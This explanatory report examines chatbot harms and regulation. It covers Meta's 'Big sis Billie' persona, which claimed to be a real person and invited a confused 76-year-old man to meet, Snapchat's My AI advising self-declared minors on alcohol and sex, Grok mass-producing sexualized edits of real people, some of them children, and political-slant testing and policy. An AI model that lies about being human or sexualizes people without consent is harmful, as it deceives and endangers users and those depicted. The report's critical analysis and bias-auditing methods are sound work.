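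Raters apply the guide when they label or compare sample replies for tuning. Typically, a second model learns to predict their judgments, then scores the chatbot's replies during training. Meta has not published its exact procedure.

Under Meta's standards, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Tuning can remove the distinction between acceptable and preferable. Suppose teasing a customer is acceptable under the garden shop's guide, and raters must choose between a plain reply and a teasing one. They find teasing more fun and choose it 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. A common form of tuning multiplies the model's original odds of teasing by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, where a smaller β lets the ratings change the model more. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 4², or 16. A model that used to tease in 10% of replies, or at odds of 1 to 9, would then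 tease in 64%, or at odds of 16 to 9.

If the guide had forbidden teasing, raters might have chosen the plain reply 95% of the time. The multiplier would then be (1/19)², and the model would tease in about one in 3,250 replies. A single line in the guide therefore determines whether the model teases often or rarely, even though nobody asked for more teasing.

Testing before release may not catch the problem, because testers who use the same guide will approve any reply it allows. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery for a similar reason. Deleting a line from the guide doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The operator has to tune the model again with new labels, or block the behavior with an instruction or a filter.

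### "Big sis Billie"

When Meta deleted its celebrity characters, it kept a version of Billie on Facebook Messenger without Jenner's face. In March 2025 this character, now called "Big sis Billie", messaged with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had had a stroke and had recently become confused at times. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. His daughter said every message from the chatbot after that was flirtatious. He asked several times whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied that it was, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York.

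His wife and children tried to keep him at home. On the evening of 25 March he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. He was making the trip because a chatbot had invited him, though he could have fallen on any hurried walk in the dark. The family gave Reuters the transcript, and Meta declined to comment on his death.

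The whole conversation ran to about a thousand words, so the slow persona drift seen in Sydney's long chats doesn't explain the chatbot's behavior. Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play. Horwitz found nothing in the standards that stopped a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie and other Meta characters still suggested meetings and insisted that they were real when a Reuters reporter chatted with them.

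The app did display a notice at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, next to the blue check mark Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. New York has since required companion chatbots to disclose, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they aren't human. This chat already had a notice at the start. A rule against claiming to be human would have dealt more directly with the answer that persuaded him.

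### The case for role-play among adults

Meta removed the passages about children but still allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic role-play with adults. There are reasonable arguments for this. Adults read and write erotic fiction, and a private fantasy with a program need not harm anyone else. Meta's product staff had encouraged people to use the characters for planning vacations and doing homework, but the Journal reported that people still mainly used them for companionship, often with romantic overtones. Users Meta turned away could go to smaller companies with fewer safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for treating adults like adults when he announced a plan to allow erotica for verified adult users. The company later delayed the plan. xAI had already given Grok flirtatious companion characters.

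Wongbandue's widow, Linda, also saw some use for digital companions, especially for older people with depression, but she objected to making romance central to them. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, said there was nothing inherently bad about venting to a chatbot or asking it for advice without being judged. But she argued that companies that profit from heavy use have a reason to exploit people's wish to feel seen and validated.

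The argument from adult freedom depends on the user being an adult, knowing that the character is software, and having chosen the role-play. Wongbandue met only the first condition. Operators can also mistake children for adults, since some children register with false birth dates. The argument doesn't easily cover characters who present themselves as minors. At the time of the Journal's tests, Meta let adults have romantic role-play with bots that described themselves as high-school aged. An operator could better meet the conditions by keeping romance off until a verified adult turned it on, and by making every character disclose that it is software when asked.

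### Inquiries and limits for teenagers

Officials had raised concerns before Reuters published the standards. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg about chatbots and young people in September 2023. In May 2025 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) posted a letter to Meta about its AI personas. The letter noted that nearly a billion people used the company's assistant each month. The day after the Reuters reports, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry and asked Meta for drafts of the standards and the names of the people responsible. In October he introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In a new letter on his office's site, Markey cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

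In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The recipients included Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Character.AI, which makes chatbot characters. Such orders can support a later case but are not accusations of lawbreaking.

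Meta tightened its rules for teenagers in stages. In late August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with them, and in January 2026 it announced it would suspend their access to its AI characters while it built a new version. For its main assistant, it adopted the standard of films suitable for ages 13 and up, according to A24's *Meta anunció nuevas herramientas para acompañar las experiencias de los adolescentes*. Parents who supervise an account can see the topics their child asks about but not the conversations, and Meta extended this to its separate AI app in October 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

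A film rating is easy to explain, but it was designed for stories that are the same for every viewer. A chatbot's reply can be mild on its own and still be bad for the person reading it. Meta's later work on suicide and self-harm is better suited to conversation. Meta reported in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that more than 75 mental health clinicians had reviewed its assistant's replies to hundreds of prompts. The company also began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of self-harm. Software flags the chat, and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert.

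### Lawsuits

The largest settlement over Meta's treatment of young people was mainly about the design of its social networks. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay states up to $17 billion over ten years, or about $18 billion with a separate Texas agreement. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the main changes that California's attorney general announced, such as a default two-hour daily limit and a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and none of them deals with chatbots. At the end of October Meta also settled with the last of its opponents in a Los Angeles test case about addictive apps, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

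States' chatbot lawsuits have mostly targeted companies whose main product is a chatbot. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in January 2026, and Pennsylvania followed in May, accusing its chatbots of posing as doctors (Gold, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*). Florida sued OpenAI in June, partly because parents can't see what their children tell ChatGPT. Meta's new controls have the same limit, although a teenager who wants to ask about a sensitive subject may be safer with that privacy. OpenAI replied to Florida that it had built protections for minors, including age prediction. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

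### My AI at the top of Snapchat

Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, got a chatbot two years before the reports about Meta. Its operator, Snap, released My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone in April. Snap pinned it to the top of every user's chat list, above their friends, and at first only subscribers could remove it. Many users complained. People who open a separate app to try a chatbot have chosen to use one, but Snapchat added My AI to the chat lists of all its users, including 13-year-olds, without asking them.

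In tests in March 2023, Snapchat's My AI gave inappropriate advice to adults posing as minors. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler told it that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. A tester from the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology posed as a 13-year-old girl about to have sex for the first time, with a 31-year-old man. My AI offered suggestions for the occasion instead of a warning.

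Snap did not defend these replies. It said in April that it had begun giving the chatbot a signal based on each user's birth date, so that it would consider age even if the user hadn't mentioned it. The change was sensible, but the testers had stated their ages, so the model had also failed to use information already in its context. Snap added that only 0.01% of My AI's replies had broken its rules. By June it was reporting that users had sent the chatbot more than 10 billion messages. At that rate, 10 billion replies would include about a million violations.

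On 15 August 2023 My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, posted a story, which is a picture or video that friends can view for a day. The story lasted about a second and seemed to show a wall and part of a ceiling. The chatbot then stopped answering, and some users feared it had filmed somebody's room. Snap blamed a temporary outage and said My AI had no feature for posting stories, but it didn't explain where the picture had come from.

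In October 2023 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in a preliminary enforcement notice that Snap might have failed to properly assess My AI's privacy risks before launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator, satisfied with the new version, closed the case in May 2024 without a final order. The case concerned Snap's assessment of the risks of collecting children's data, so its outcome doesn't show that My AI's advice had become safe.

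In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about My AI's alleged risks to young users to the US Justice Department. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate, identified no tangible harm and raised free speech concerns. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who also opposed the referral on free speech grounds, became the agency's chairman days later. The Justice Department announced no case in the months that followed. Under Ferguson, the FTC nonetheless sent Snap one of the seven orders that September.

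Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over My AI and features such as disappearing messages, and accused the company of misleading parents about the app's safety. In a separate test case in Los Angeles, Snap was the only remaining defendant at the end of October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta settles, leaving Snap sole defendant in new social media trial*. The two young plaintiffs blame the apps for compulsive use, and the court had scheduled opening statements for 4 November.

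## Grok's sexualized edits of real people and the regulators' response

Grok published its worst images on X, whereas Meta's chatbots and Snapchat's My AI sent most of their worst replies in private messages. Around New Year 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photos, some of them children, and it posted the results where anyone could see them, including the people pictured. Governments objected within days, but by early December 2026 neither Britain's regulator nor the European Commission had decided whether X had broken the law.

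### How the editing feature worked

Users could edit a photo on X by replying to it and asking Grok, in ordinary words, to change it. An image model altered the photo, and Grok's account posted the new version. X introduced the feature on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Interest then surged, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

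Apps that undress people in photos have existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Their users had to find the app, upload a photo and then share the result, whereas X had the photos, the tool and the audience in one place. xAI had also made sexual content part of Grok by adding a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025 (TechSpot, 2026). xAI blamed retired instructions for Grok's praise of Hitler that July, but the editing feature worked roughly as xAI had built it to.

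### The checks that could have stopped it

Grok did not check whether the person in a photo had consented to the edit. A full check is difficult because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consents, but X knew which account had posted each photo and which was requesting the edit. If X had let only the poster request edits, strangers could not have altered a woman's selfie in her own thread, although they could still have downloaded and reposted it.

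An age check would have been unreliable. A model that estimates age from faces and correctly identifies 95% of children would still allow 5,000 of every 100,000 requests for sexualized edits of children's photos. Most of those photos would probably show teenagers, who are the hardest to tell from adults. An operator that refuses to sexualize any real person doesn't need to estimate ages for this purpose.

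Clothing is also hard to judge from the finished image alone. A nudity filter will pass a picture of a woman in a bikini, which would be harmless if she had posted it herself. The harm comes from the edit, so the software would need to compare the edited image with the original.

Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, about 340 a minute, which was too many for anyone to review before posting. xAI could have sent each result privately to the user who asked for it, or required the photo's owner to approve it first. Private delivery alone would have spared people some public humiliation, but it would also have hidden the scale of the problem from outsiders.

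Grok's instructions seem to have made these gaps worse. Virginia's attorney general says in a lawsuit that the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). A model that follows these lines will tend to comply with ambiguous requests. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report based on internal documents and cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

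### Counting the images

The New York Times got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. For a sample of the images, one AI model picked out those that contained women and another classified them as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate, classified a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It then extrapolated its results to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, had published its analysis of a sample of similar size, *Grok Generating Flood of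 Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January.

| Study | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted 1–7 January | Sexualized images of women | "At least" 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
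| Center for Countering Digital Hate | The same 20,000 | Sexualized images that likely showed children | 101 images, or about 23,000 in total |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics | The same images | People who appeared to be 18 or younger | 2% |

The first two studies differ largely because they counted different things. The center would count Musk's picture of himself in a bikini as sexualized, but the newspaper counted only images of women. The newspaper also called its estimate conservative. The 2% that AI Forensics reported is higher than the center's 0.5% partly because it covers anyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexualized. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge age.

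The estimate of 23,000 is based on 101 images in a random sample, each representing about 231 images in the total. Another random sample of the same size could easily have contained as few as 82 such images or as many as 122, which would have put the estimate anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could push it further in either direction.

Later accounts often drop this uncertainty. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which turns the middle of a range into a minimum. Child sexual abuse material is also a legal category, and a picture that the center counted as sexualized because it shows swimwear may not meet the legal definition. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident entry labeled as AI-generated, calls all three million images non-consensual.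 But according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the center did not analyze the original photos or the prompts and did not determine consent. Women complained on X about pictures of themselves, so many of the subjects clearly had not agreed, but nobody has measured the share.

These counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Nobody outside the company knows how many images people made privately with Grok's separate app and website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, reported that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

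X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After a post was removed, its image could still be opened through a direct link.

### What X and xAI changed

In the first days of January, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot writes replies on that account, so this may not have been a company statement. X's safety team responded officially on 3 January, warning that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content risked suspension and legal consequences, but it announced no fix (Ars Technica, 2026, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*).

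X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Punishing those users is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether X is also responsible, since xAI's model made the pictures and Grok's account published them.

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still edit images to undress people, and the web version of Grok remained free, according to Futurism (2026).

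X announced stricter limits on 14 January, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The same request to generate an image could therefore succeed in one country and fail in another, depending on how the company read local law. TechSpot mentioned reports that users could easily get around the block on edits.

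Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok's account was mostly ignoring requests for bikini pictures but still producing pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither limit applied to the app or the website.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reported that the chatbot still made sexualized images of people after being told that they did not consent. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reported that it did so even when the reporters warned that the subjects were vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* adds that the reporters had described some of the subjects as abuse victims. Grok's public account no longer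 produced as many sexualized images as before.

Tests by nine people can't establish how often this happened in ordinary use, but in those tests the model had the information it needed and didn't act on it. Snapchat's My AI had made the same mistake when testers told it their ages. Refusing was technically possible, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama turned down similar requests, according to dev.ua. xAI did not answer Reuters' questions in detail and sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

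### Blocks and prosecutors

Some governments acted before any investigation had finished. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. French ministers reported X to prosecutors over content they called "manifestly illegal", and India's IT ministry demanded that X remove obscene material and report on its compliance, according to Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X*.

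Vergnolle also links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That motive would be harder to prove than the existence of the images.

A national block takes effect quickly and doesn't require proof that a company broke a particular rule. It also cuts off people who use Grok only to look things up.

### Ofcom's investigation

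Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. In an October update, Ofcom said it had used its formal powers to gather extensive information about how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports. It had not reached a conclusion. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X failed in its duties, it will issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

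Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. It still persuaded the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, to bar people in the UK from using the service's image tool to view, make or share pornographic content, and to stop the service's companion characters from having sexually explicit conversations with them.

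Ofcom also says that the company acted in January to stop the standalone service from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. But the New York Times found on 22 January that the new limits did not extend to the app or website, and the Reuters tests are also hard to reconcile with Ofcom's account. The restriction may have come later than Ofcom's wording suggests, or it may not have worked well.

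The investigation also found that some accounts whose users X had not verified as adults could see pornography that was supposed to be age-restricted. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

### The Digital Services Act case

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Very large platforms such as X must identify and reduce the serious risks their services create, and must submit a specific risk assessment before they launch a feature that changes those risks significantly. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission can impose interim measures, accept commitments from X or find X in breach of the law. It said that opening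 a case does not decide the outcome. The case was still open in early December.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Grok had been replying publicly on X since March 2025, though the reports may predate the editing feature. The Commission had asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, partly because of Grok's antisemitic posts, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

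The dispute may depend on whether X's legal duties cover Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If X could leave a chatbot that posts in its threads out of its assessment, any platform could reduce its duties by choosing which features to list. Her argument is persuasive, but it is one scholar's reading, and the Commission hasn't ruled on it.

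In December 2025, the Commission had fined X €120 million in a separate case over deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers. The US government has said it will support Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also opened an inquiry into X over the images, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

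### Lawsuits in the United States

California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. Virginia also argues that the paid-only limit of 8 January "simply made that generation profitable".

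Virginia also accuses X of making false or misleading statements in January about its new limits, because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. The companies could answer that the 14 January announcement mentioned only the Grok account and "Grok in X". The court may have to consider both what the statement literally covered and what ordinary readers would have understood.

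Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, so the total depends mainly on what the court counts as one violation. A thousand violations would cost the companies $2.5 million, and a million would cost $2.5 billion.

The company behind Grok, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, said that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such images.

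The two states' complaints rely heavily on news investigations, so they add little independent evidence about how many images Grok made. The published instructions are easier to check than the claim about the companies' motives. Vergnolle also cites earlier court allegations, including that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails".

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

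The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026 as part of changes to the EU's AI Act. The ban, which began to apply on 2 December, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without consent. Providers may not sell such a system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards, and people may not use one to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

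Supporters of the ban say earlier law applied too late. Michael McNamara, the rapporteur who helped steer the ban through Parliament, said that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the ban stops it "at source", according to The Journal. In remarks reported by Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped design the ban, said the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He thought legislators should go after the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

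Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best response, because the DSA already required X to look for such risks and reduce them. Marsh, of the research group AlgorithmWatch, makes a similar case in *Sexualized images on X*, writing that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, that X blocked the group's research into it, and that the Commission needs to do more. On this view, a regulator that hasn't used its existing powers in the clearest case, involving images of children, will not do better with new ones.

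Vergnolle and Marsh are probably right that existing law was enough for Grok's posts on X. The images appeared on a platform that already had duties to assess and reduce such risks, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened cases within weeks. But Ofcom could not investigate the standalone app, which shows that a law written for platforms can fail to cover a chatbot that people use privately. The EU ban applies to the AI system wherever it runs, and regulators enforcing it don't have to argue over whether Grok is part of X.

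Many regulators aren't ready to enforce the ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. That day the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services.

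It is also unclear how much of what Grok posted in January the ban would cover. The images that alarmed politicians included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. Such an edit can humiliate a woman who has not consented to it, but a bikini covers what most people would call intimate parts. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

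## Disputes over political slant and the policy that followed

Political slant, a consistent tendency to favor one party or ideology, is harder to prove than the problems with Grok's images, where regulators could point to particular pictures. One reply seldom shows slant, and people disagree about what a neutral reply would look like. American politicians have complained about slant in chatbots since 2023, and in July 2025 President Trump made neutrality a condition for selling language models to the federal government.

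### How slant gets into a chatbot

Slant can start in the training data. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Ceron and colleagues, who ran a left-right classifier over English text used in pretraining and post-training and found that most of it leaned left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares models' wording with that of members of Congress. Models without chat tuning leaned toward Democrats' language, but much less than finished chatbots did, which suggests that post-training adds much of the slant. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is limited because Democrats' terms, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republicans' terms, such as "balanced budget".

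Post-training can add political slant unintentionally, because tuning can amplify raters' mild preference for one side's phrasing, as it did with the teasing shop assistant. Changing the system prompt works faster, and xAI's edits shifted Grok's answers within days.

Refusal rules can make a chatbot politically slanted without producing any slanted text, so their effect is easy to miss. A chatbot that writes a speech for one candidate but refuses to write one for the opponent is slanted even if every sentence is accurate. A neutrally worded rule can have the same effect. If a chatbot won't dispute official medical advice, it will refuse more requests from whichever party's supporters dispute that advice more often.

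### Questionnaires and writing tasks

The easiest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a survey. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer with a single word, such as "Support" or "Oppose". On average, xAI's Grok models gave the most conservative answers.

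Surveys make it easy to compare models with voters, but few people ask a chatbot for one-word opinions. The format forces a model that would normally explain both sides to pick one, and telling it to pretend may produce a prediction of how voters would answer instead of what it would tell a user.

*IssueBench* (2025) examines what models write when people ask for help with writing. For 20 issues, it compares the models with self-identified Democratic and Republican voters on the same scale. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On 10 issues they were more extreme than voters of either party, mostly in the progressive direction. The paper doesn't establish whether the 20 issues represent American politics as a whole, and a different selection could change the averages.

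### Ratings by people from both parties

Another method is to ask the public. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models. The raters thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest left, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's. They placed xAI's models second, although Grok had ranked as the most conservative under the survey method. The studies used different questions and formats, and a model can choose conservative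 options on a survey and still write paragraphs that sound progressive.

The agreement between the parties is the strongest evidence here because it makes the result harder to dismiss as one side's grievance, but it doesn't show that the answers were wrong. Harrison gives the example of an Alibaba model's answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty, which didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters reasonably saw that as one-sided, but they might also see slant in an accurate answer that they disliked. Hall acknowledges that what users find neutral may not be correct, and that large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly.

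When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users rated the answers as less biased, more trustworthy and higher in quality. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to reduce slant even if no law requires it.

### Tests that the laboratories publish

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had an interest in good results, published their own tests for political bias in the autumn of 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that politicians in both parties had asked for proof that models were unbiased. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

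OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades the answers for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that amplifies the user's stance, dismissal of the user's view, and unjustified refusals. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and the liberal ones biased the answers more than the conservative ones. Part of the slant therefore comes from the user's wording, much as Grok copied the tone of the posts around it.

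OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any political bias. The total includes replies on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one reply in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all replies would equal 2% of the political ones. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources can add slant.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. The company ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

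| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The gaps between the top four are too small to matter. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the others ran with one, so GPT-5's score may not describe ChatGPT as people use it. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with the original grader on 92% of the pairs. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on how strict the grader is.

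AI graders may also misjudge where the political center is. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Labeling articles is a different task from comparing two essays, but these results are a reason to check AI graders against the judgments of people from both parties.

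Paired-prompt tests don't account for cases where the evidence favors one side, so a model that writes equally persuasive essays for and against a false claim gets a perfect score. They also don't detect slant in the answer to a single ordinary question, which Hall and his colleagues measured.

### Detecting a change of instructions

None of these methods was designed to detect an operator quietly changing a chatbot's politics. The New York Times could compare Grok's answers under successive prompts only because xAI had published the prompts. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the chatbot's replies.

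An auditor asks the chatbot the same questions many times on two dates. Software converts the replies into numbers, as Ko and Geiping did with their debates, averages those from each date and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the replies to each question between the dates and measures again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four shuffles produce averages at least as dissimilar as the real ones, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time, and the test detects a change.

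Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4 with prompts based on its real one. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which they had altered the prompt and none of the 13 in which they hadn't. The simulation did not measure the effects of xAI's own edits. In regular use, a weekly check on one topic at their 5% threshold would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A real alarm would show that the answers had changed but not in which direction, so an edit that removed slant would also trigger one.

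### From poems to official demands

In early 2023 ChatGPT users shared examples in which it wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. OpenAI replied that its guidelines barred raters from favoring any political group. Conservatives had a fair complaint, since the two requests differed only in the name.

Officials later asked companies for records. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies about whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. In July Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. A chatbot shouldn't present such a ranking as fact, but any model that answers the question has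 to put someone last, and there is no agreed measure for deciding who.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, which matches Gemini's 2024 images, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups.

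The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" prohibits models from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can disclose such judgments by publishing the system prompt or other documentation, so a hidden instruction like the one that told Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would be a clearer breach than a published one.

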